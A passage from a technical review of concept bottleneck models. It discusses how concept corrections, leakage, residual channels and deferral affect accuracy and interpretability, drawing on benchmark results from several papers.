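The same benchmark also replaces the perfect corrections with those of either a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025 that receives a sharper image of the robot. The table shows the CBM's accuracy in percent for different limits on the number of concepts corrected per robot.

| Concept list | Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
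|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "pointy feet" | Perfect | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| | Expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| | Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Six foot shapes | Perfect | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| | Expert | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| | Language model | 77.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.3 |

When "pointy feet" is on the list, the expert helps most by correcting a single concept, probably because an expert who checks every concept also overwrites values that were already right. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven concepts right is only about 21%.

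The language model also answers about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but it helps far less because its mistakes are concentrated on knees, which the CBM most often needs corrected. It is right about knees only half the time. When the researchers gave the language model the expert's answers about knees and changed nothing else, its result for one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Someone choosing an expert, human or automated, should therefore measure accuracy on the concepts that the model being corrected gets wrong, because an average over all concepts can hide poor accuracy on those.

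A correction also has no effect if the label predictor gives the concept no weight. In another test, the researchers stopped the label predictor from counting knees as evidence against a robot being a Glorp, a restriction that a developer might choose because both types can have knees. This set the weight of knees to zero. Accuracy before any corrections rose because the model no longer relied on a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the restriction.

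### Bird curves with 112 and 22 concepts

An intervention curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as a user corrects more concepts. The shortened CUB list on which Espinosa Zarlenga found that some leaky models stop improving has 22 concepts, from 7 of the 28 groups of related concepts, chosen at random. The models that improved with all 112 concepts but not with these 22 were:

- jointly trained CBMs, whether they pass on probabilities or raw scores
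- post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to a finished black box, with or without a residual
- hybrid CBMs with 500 extra values that have no assigned meaning and go to the label predictor alongside the concepts
- CEMs trained without random interventions

Independently trained CBMs kept improving, as did hybrid CBMs with only a few extra values and CEMs whose training included random corrections. Several of these models leak too, so leakage alone does not explain the failures. The outcome also depends on whether a correction leaves the leaked information intact and whether the label predictor has learned to use corrected values. In the large hybrid model, for example, the 500 extra values can hold most of the information needed to predict the label, so the label predictor can be accurate without relying much on the 22 concepts.

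Accuracy curves on CUB probably overstate how much corrections would help if a person made them from one photograph, because the usual species-level labels help identify the species even when a concept is not visible. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy after correcting 32 of 112 concepts, presumably with such labels. *Measuring What Matters* used per-image annotations for 25 of the species, and correcting all 312 attributes raised a CBM's accuracy from 39.6% to only 70.6%. The two models differ in other ways, and the second result comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

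### Choosing what to correct

Checking all 112 concepts in every photograph is impractical, so users have to choose which samples and concepts to check first. The routing method of Ghosh and colleagues can help them choose samples, because its later experts tend to receive harder ones. On CUB with the vision transformer, they corrected 20 concepts in only the photographs covered by the last two experts, and accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. If both figures refer to all photographs covered by experts, these corrections removed more than half of the errors.

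This suggests that locating groups can reduce the work of correcting concept values, but it doesn't show by how much. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare the result with the same number of corrections on randomly chosen photographs, and they did not run the test on other models because those have no comparable way to pick out hard samples. The gain comes from photographs that an expert handles. The left-over photographs go to a residual that ignores concept values, so correcting those values can help only if it causes a selector to send the photograph to an expert instead.

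In the robot benchmark, the method chooses the robot and the concept to correct by *responsiveness*, the probability that a correction will change the model's answer. If "yellow breast" has a probability of 0.6 and the answer would change only if the concept were absent, its responsiveness is 0.4. The method makes a correction only if the highest responsiveness is above 0.2, even in the table's "All" column. With perfect corrections and "pointy feet" on the list, correcting at most one concept per robot achieved nearly the whole gain, 91.8% compared with 92.0%.

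However, responsiveness cannot find a missing concept, because it covers only listed concepts and relies on the model's own probabilities. In the 200-sample example, a confident and correct "c absent" has a responsiveness near zero, so the method would skip a sample of R that the model misclassifies as Q. Skipping it saves the user a useless check but doesn't correct the error.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) also chooses concepts separately for each sample. It approximates the label predictor with a sum of small decision trees, in which each path tests at most three concepts. For each sample, it ranks the paths by how unevenly they affect the scores of the classes, and the user checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path first. The method was tested on CUB and on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the backgrounds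 of each species change between training and testing. On TravelingBirds, the tree model needed 7 rounds of corrections to reach the accuracy that a linear label predictor reached after 30. Before any corrections, the trees were about four points less accurate than the original model, so they are an advantage only if someone corrects the concepts.

They also counted "uncorrectable" samples, which stayed wrong after every recommended correction, in two sets of texts. Their method left fewer of these than ranking by linear weights or choosing at random, although the test used only a small set of errors labelled by three doctoral students. Uncorrectable samples are the most useful ones for finding missing concepts, because if an answer is still wrong after a user has corrected every concept on the list, the fault must lie in the list, the label predictor or the recorded answer.

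*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* instead orders the concepts by importance and has label predictors for lists of different lengths. On CelebA, the face dataset, accuracy was almost perfect after correcting 3 of the 40 concepts. On CUB, the predictor made for 16 concepts reached 88.7% accuracy when all 16 were corrected, while the predictor made for all 112 reached 83.0% with the same corrections. The paper attributes this gap to the full predictor's inputs, which mix corrected values of zero or one with uncorrected probabilities.

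Even with a complete list of concepts, a model can remain too uncertain to decide a case after a person has checked them all. In its other benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* has models classify filled-in Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, so together they determine the answer. The models pass uncertain boards to a person, who verifies some of the concepts. In three of the four architectures, the models were still too uncertain to decide 38% to 49% of these boards after the person had verified all 27 concepts. The label predictors were uncertain about boards that broke only a few rules, which adding concepts would not fix.

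### When a correct value makes the answer worse

Correcting a concept value can do harm, as the streaked bird from the discussion of leakage shows. The label predictor identifies this bird only by its "yellow breast" value of 0.6. A user looks at the photograph, sees that the breast is yellow and correctly sets the value to 1. The model then predicts the other species, because the correction removed the only information the label predictor had about the streaks.

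*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) gives the same explanation for harmful interventions in ordinary CBMs. It notes that CEMs avoid the problem because the vector that replaces the old one also comes from the image and can still carry the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concept loss more weight reduces leakage, but reduces it less in models that pass on raw scores.

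*Measuring What Matters* tested the explanation by "correcting" models with their own answers. The researchers marked a concept as present if the model gave it a probability above 0.5 and as absent otherwise, so no answer changed from present to absent or the reverse. This did not affect the CBMs trained on the two robot lists described above. With concepts written by a language model, it lowered a CBM's accuracy on the robots concerned by 7.8 points, the same drop as when the true values were supplied. With two other automated lists, it lowered accuracy by 11.3 and 5.2 points, while supplying the true values lowered it by 14.7 and 5.2.

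So most or all of the harm came from replacing the graded scores, and very little from the new values. The researchers conclude that the models relied on leakage. The test doesn't fully rule out a simpler cause. The replacement scores are near the extremes of those seen in training, and a label predictor may handle such combinations badly even if no useful information has been lost.

The pattern also appeared on real images. On photographs of skin lesions, correcting every concept raised a CBM trained on clinicians' annotations from 69.0% to 83.8%. A CBM that took its concept scores from CLIP started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image and ended at 68.8%. On the 25 bird species, the CLIP-based model fell from 84.8% to 44.5%.

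The test with a model's own answers could also help find groups that lack concepts, because it needs no annotations. An analyst can round the concept values of every sample and collect the samples whose answer changes from right to wrong. In the example, this would pick out the streaked birds. Like the leaky splits of a mixed CBM, the test can find only groups where leakage affects the answer.

Corrections can also do harm without leakage, if two errors cancel out. Suppose again that species P has a crest or a white throat but not both. A bird of this species has a white throat, but the concept predictor predicts a crest and no white throat, so the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. If the user corrects only the crest, neither feature is marked as present, and the model gives the wrong answer until the user corrects the throat too.

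Verghese and colleagues distinguish harm after partial corrections from harm after correcting every concept. They measure harm as the average loss after the corrections minus the average loss before, so a positive result means harm. In their experiments, harm was greater when the concept list was incomplete. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of jointly trained soft CBMs dipped midway through a series of corrections. Hard CBMs started with lower accuracy and improved slowly, but reached high accuracy once most concepts were correct.

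One remedy is to add the model's error on the answer when every concept has its true value to the training loss. Espinosa Zarlenga found that with this change, all the models that had stopped improving on the 22-concept list responded to corrections again. The large hybrid model then did better after several corrections than an independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, because its extra values still carried information that the list lacked. The remedy worked less well on AwA2 with only nine concepts, where the accuracy of jointly trained CBMs still dropped with the first corrections.

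Verghese and colleagues show that this training can fall short because it penalises errors only after every concept has been corrected, while a user will usually correct only a few. They add another penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. Together, the two penalties substantially reduced how often partial corrections caused harm and how large the harm was, without lowering accuracy on the concepts or the answers.

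## What can be done with a group that stays unexplained?

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing concept. The photograph may not show it, or the concept predictor may fail to learn it. A leaf with 50 birds of species Q and 50 of species R then stays mixed, and the developer has to decide what the model should do with the next bird that reaches it.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo give the user three options for such a leaf. The table lists each option with its accuracy on path 14 of their digit experiment.

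| Option | Accuracy on path 14 | What the user can learn about an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer of the hard tree | 44.91% | Which digit is the most common among training digits on this path |
| Extension with calibrated probabilities | 57.70% | Whether the network's confidence in "large length" was above a threshold |
| Extension with jointly trained values | 80.65% | Whether a value was above a threshold, though the value no longer measures confidence |

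The paper calls the majority answer the "most reliable prediction", although on this path it is wrong more than half the time. "Reliable" describes the explanation better than the answer, because the explanation uses only hard concepts. All three options are easy to report because each sample follows a single path, so a program can tell the user whether the answer came from hard concepts alone or from a leaky split.

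### Declining to answer

A fourth option is to give no answer, or to pass the case to a person. Suppose a refusal counts as 0.2 errors. The model should then refuse whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%. In the example leaf, the hard tree gets half of the 100 birds wrong, so it would refuse all of them, and those refusals would count as 20 errors.

The sub-tree from the earlier example splits the same leaf at a "yellow breast" value of 0.7. It is wrong about 25% of the 60 birds below that value, so it should refuse to classify them, which counts as 12 errors. It is wrong about 12.5% of the other 40, so it should answer for them, which adds five errors. The total is 17, compared with 20 if the sub-tree answered for every bird. Leaky values can help decide when to refuse, even for a user who would not accept them as an explanation. The error rates come from training birds, though,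 so an analyst should check them on new birds first.

A model that refuses to give a single answer can still report the candidates that remain. The path has narrowed 200 species to two, so the model can report "Q or R". Whoever takes over the case needs more than the concept values, because with those alone they would also have to guess.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso built an early concept-based model of this kind, *GlanceNets* (2022). It uses open-set recognition, which detects inputs unlike the classes in the training data. Ragkousis and Parbhoo say it rejects samples prone to leakage, but object that it depends on assumptions about the distribution of the data. The model also seems poorly suited to the example leaf, where two species share their concept values. The training data contain plenty of birds from both species, so a test for unfamiliar inputs would not reveal the overlap.

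*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a CBM to decide when to defer to a person, and allows for the person being wrong. For a group with a missing concept, the model has to defer the final prediction, because having the person check the concept values would not help if they are all already correct. A model that learns from its errors when to defer will also defer for many other reasons, such as blurred photographs, so frequent deferral in a group does not establish that a concept is missing.

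### A channel around the concepts

Developers who want an answer for every sample can give the label predictor some information directly from the input, through a *residual channel* or side channel. The model then computes f(ĉ, r), where ĉ is the predicted concepts and r is additional values with no assigned meaning. The hybrid CBMs of Mahinpei and colleagues had such a channel in 2021, and Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez developed the idea in 2022 as a remedy for leakage. If the channel carries the missing information, the concept values no longer need to and can stay hard.

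The drawback is that nobody knows what the additional values mean, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo add that they may overlap with the known concepts. The model can also come to rely on the channel instead of the concepts, because an ordinary loss on the answer does not favor the concepts. The training of CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), therefore discourages needless use of the channel.

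*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) deals with another weakness. In most residual models, correcting a concept leaves the residual values unchanged, even if they reflect the same mistake. The 2026 model, Res-SCBM, treats the raw scores of concepts and residual values as one joint normal distribution, so that it can estimate how they vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model adjusts the related residual values too. With one concept and one residual value, the rule is

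new mean of r = old mean of r + [cov(c, r) / var(c)] × (corrected score − predicted score)

Suppose the predicted score for "yellow breast" is −1 and the corrected score is 3. If the score's variance is 1 and its covariance with the residual value is 0.5, the mean of the residual value rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the covariance is zero, the mean does not change. To avoid extreme corrections, the model uses the 95th percentile of the concept's predicted probabilities in training for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

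The table compares percentages of correct answers before any corrections. The last row gives the result of a linear classifier that receives the true concept values.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| CEM | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM, 20 residual values | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
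| Black box | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier, true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

The residual values add at most about two points to the hard CBM with the full lists, but with the short lists they add 20 points for the birds and 24 for the other animals. On AwA2 with nine concepts, Res-SCBM also beats the linear classifier by almost 16 points. De Santis and colleagues found that a flexible rule over nine AwA2 concepts did hardly better than a linear one, so most of this advantage must come from information outside the list.

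The result for the birds is more mixed. The linear classifier fails on about 15% of the photographs, but Res-SCBM gains 20 points over the hard CBM. At least five of those points must therefore come from photographs that could have been classified correctly from the true concept values. In those photographs no concept is missing, and the channel makes up for concepts that the network predicted wrongly.

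The black box does not use concepts, so shortening the concept list should not affect it. Its accuracy still differs by almost four points between the two versions of CUB, which casts some doubt on small differences in the table. Res-SCBM's lead over the black box on the short list is slightly smaller than that difference.

The size of the channel matters if the training loss has no term that rewards correct answers after concept corrections. On the short CUB list, a version with 500 residual values trained without that term hardly improved, however many concepts the researchers corrected. With the term, versions with 20 and 500 values responded about equally well to corrections, and accuracy rose above 90% once all 22 concepts were correct.

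### Reporting when the channel decides

A user needs to know whether the channel affected a particular answer, which an average over the dataset cannot show. In the 200-sample example, a channel that changes a quarter of the answers overall might change none where c is present and half where c is absent.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* shows, for two photographs, how strongly the concepts and residual values vary together. This helps predict which residual values will move after a correction, but it does not measure how much they contributed to the answer. However, the label predictor is linear, so an analyst can calculate the contribution. For each random draw of values that the model makes, the score of a class is

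score = constant + Σ (weight × concept value) + Σ (weight × residual value)

The analyst can replace the residual values with their averages over the dataset and check whether the answer changes. For a streaked bird, the concepts might give Q and R equal scores while the residual values add 2 to the score of Q. The probability of Q is then e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. The report to the user could say, "The listed concepts fit Q and R equally well, but other information in the photograph favours Q."

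The same test works for groups. An analyst can compute the share of changed answers in each leaf of a hard tree and look for leaves where it is high. These leaves are only candidates for unexplained groups, because residual values can duplicate concepts. Removing those values may change an answer that the concepts could have determined.

The test is easier on some architectures than on others. A post-hoc CBM with a residual adds a separate predictor's output to the concept-based scores, so an analyst can leave that output out. In a CEM, each concept's vector mixes the concept with other information, so there is no separate part to remove.

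### The case against leakage

Researchers disagree about whether models should use such information at all. Parisini and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2026, hold that leakage undermines interpretability, and they measure it with two scores for a whole model. The *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) is based on how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the annotated concept does. The *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) does the same for what one concept reveals about another. In symbols, the two kinds of leakage occur when

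I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y) and I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

These scores can be high even when the concept list is complete, so a high CTL score does not by itself show that a concept is missing. Suppose a crest determines which of two equally common species a bird belongs to, while a yellow breast is irrelevant. If the soft value for "yellow breast" also encodes the crest, it carries 1 bit about the species, whereas the true annotation carries none, so both kinds of leakage are present. But the soft value adds no information about the species once all the true concept values are known, so I(y; ĉ | c), the measure that Ragkousis and Parbhoo use, is zero.

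The main evidence for the two scores is that they strongly predict how a model responds to corrections, and do so better than earlier measures. Leakage therefore matters in practice, because a user who corrects a leaky concept may destroy information that the answer depended on. Parisini and colleagues also trace leakage to causes that a developer can look for, including missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor.

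The paper's criticism of CEMs changed between versions. The 2025 preprint reported substantial leakage regardless of the training settings. The 2026 version accepts that CEMs carry information about the answer by design, and distinguishes this from leakage between concepts and from what it calls alignment leakage.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. To state them, he splits each concept's representation into a part that changes when a user corrects the concept and a part that does not. He writes R for the parts that do not change, taken together across all concepts.

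*Sufficiency* requires that the remainders contain all the information about the answer that the input has and the concepts lack:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

*Localisation* requires that everything a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes. The correction then has the intended effect and leaves the rest unchanged.

To encourage sufficiency, he uses the additional loss from his correction experiments, which is the error that remains once all concepts are correct. With a flexible enough label predictor, its lowest possible value is

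H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

The data fix H(y | c), so the model can reduce the loss only by increasing the information in R. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised, so it does not show that training will localise them. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that it will relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Using the values that a correction changes should be simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

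He tested this on a network with no concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 of its internal values with the true values of 22 concepts and penalised wrong answers. After training, the network's own versions of those values predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This supports the hypothesis, although an independently trained CBM reached 0.94.

His strongest example is a hybrid CBM with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values, trained on CUB with the additional loss. It predicted concepts almost as well as the independent CBM, and its species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM. He also compared the five largest weights each model used for each species and found that, on average, the two models shared 4.3 of them. Two independent CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the additional loss shared 2.0 with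 the independent CBM. He asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent CBM does.

The two models' accuracies differ by almost 26 points, so the models must disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs. A user who reads the five most important concepts would see nearly the same explanation from both, which cannot account for the difference. The weights outside the top five also matter. If all values lie between 0 and 1, five inputs with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 to a score, while 500 inputs with a weight of 0.1 can add up to 50.

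Espinosa Zarlenga's best reply is that a model without leakage gives the same partial explanation with lower accuracy. This is true, but the gap in the explanation is easier to see in the model without leakage. In the example leaf, the hard model gives each species a probability of 50%, so a user can see that the concepts do not distinguish the two species. The leaky model might give Q a probability of 88% beside the same list of concepts. Reporting when the residual channel changes an answer would remove much of this objection.

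Espinosa Zarlenga accepts two other concerns about leakage as legitimate and does not try to refute them. Leakage can severely weaken the effect of corrections when new data differ from the training data, and it can help a model exploit misleading cues, such as backgrounds. He regards misleading cues, though, as a problem for neural networks in general.

### What confining leakage to groups would settle

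The two sides disagree less once the data are divided into groups. Where the true concept values determine the answer, I(y; x | c) is zero, so even Espinosa Zarlenga's condition requires no more information about the answer. In the 200-sample example, both sides should therefore reject leakage where c is present. They still disagree about the samples where c is absent, for which the input may contain up to 1 bit of information about the answer that the concepts lack.

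Dividing the results this way would also test how much of the benefit comes from making up for missing concepts. The hybrid CBM gained 26 points with 22 concepts. If its list was as informative as the 22-concept list in the table, whose true values identify 85% of the photographs, then at least ten of those points came from photographs that did not need another concept. Leakage may still be useful for those photographs, but incomplete concepts do not justify it, and a better concept predictor would be an alternative.

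Restricting where a model can use soft values can greatly reduce its accuracy. On the full digit task, Ragkousis and Parbhoo's joint mixed tree reached 83.2%, compared with 98.2% for a jointly trained Entropy-Net that could use soft values everywhere. With hard concepts, Entropy-Net did slightly worse than the tree, so it is not simply a better label predictor for this task. Some of the 15-point gap may still come from the tree's yes-or-no tests, which use soft values more crudely than a network does.

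The mixed CBM also fails the localisation condition. It stores both the concept and the leaked information in one number, so correcting that number for the streaked bird still erases the clue about the streaks. A residual channel used only in unresolved leaves would avoid this. Schwartz and colleagues come close by sending whole leaves to a black box. If that black box could choose only among the species in the leaf, the concepts would still explain why the answer was narrowed to Q or R, and the user would know that no named concept explained the final choice.

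Such a model could show where more information is needed and how much it improves the answers, but people would still have to decide whether an accurate answer without a named reason is better than a refusal. Espinosa Zarlenga points to user studies in which people were reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability. That preference may be reasonable for someone counting birds, but a doctor who can order another scan has a better option than a guess or an unexplained answer.
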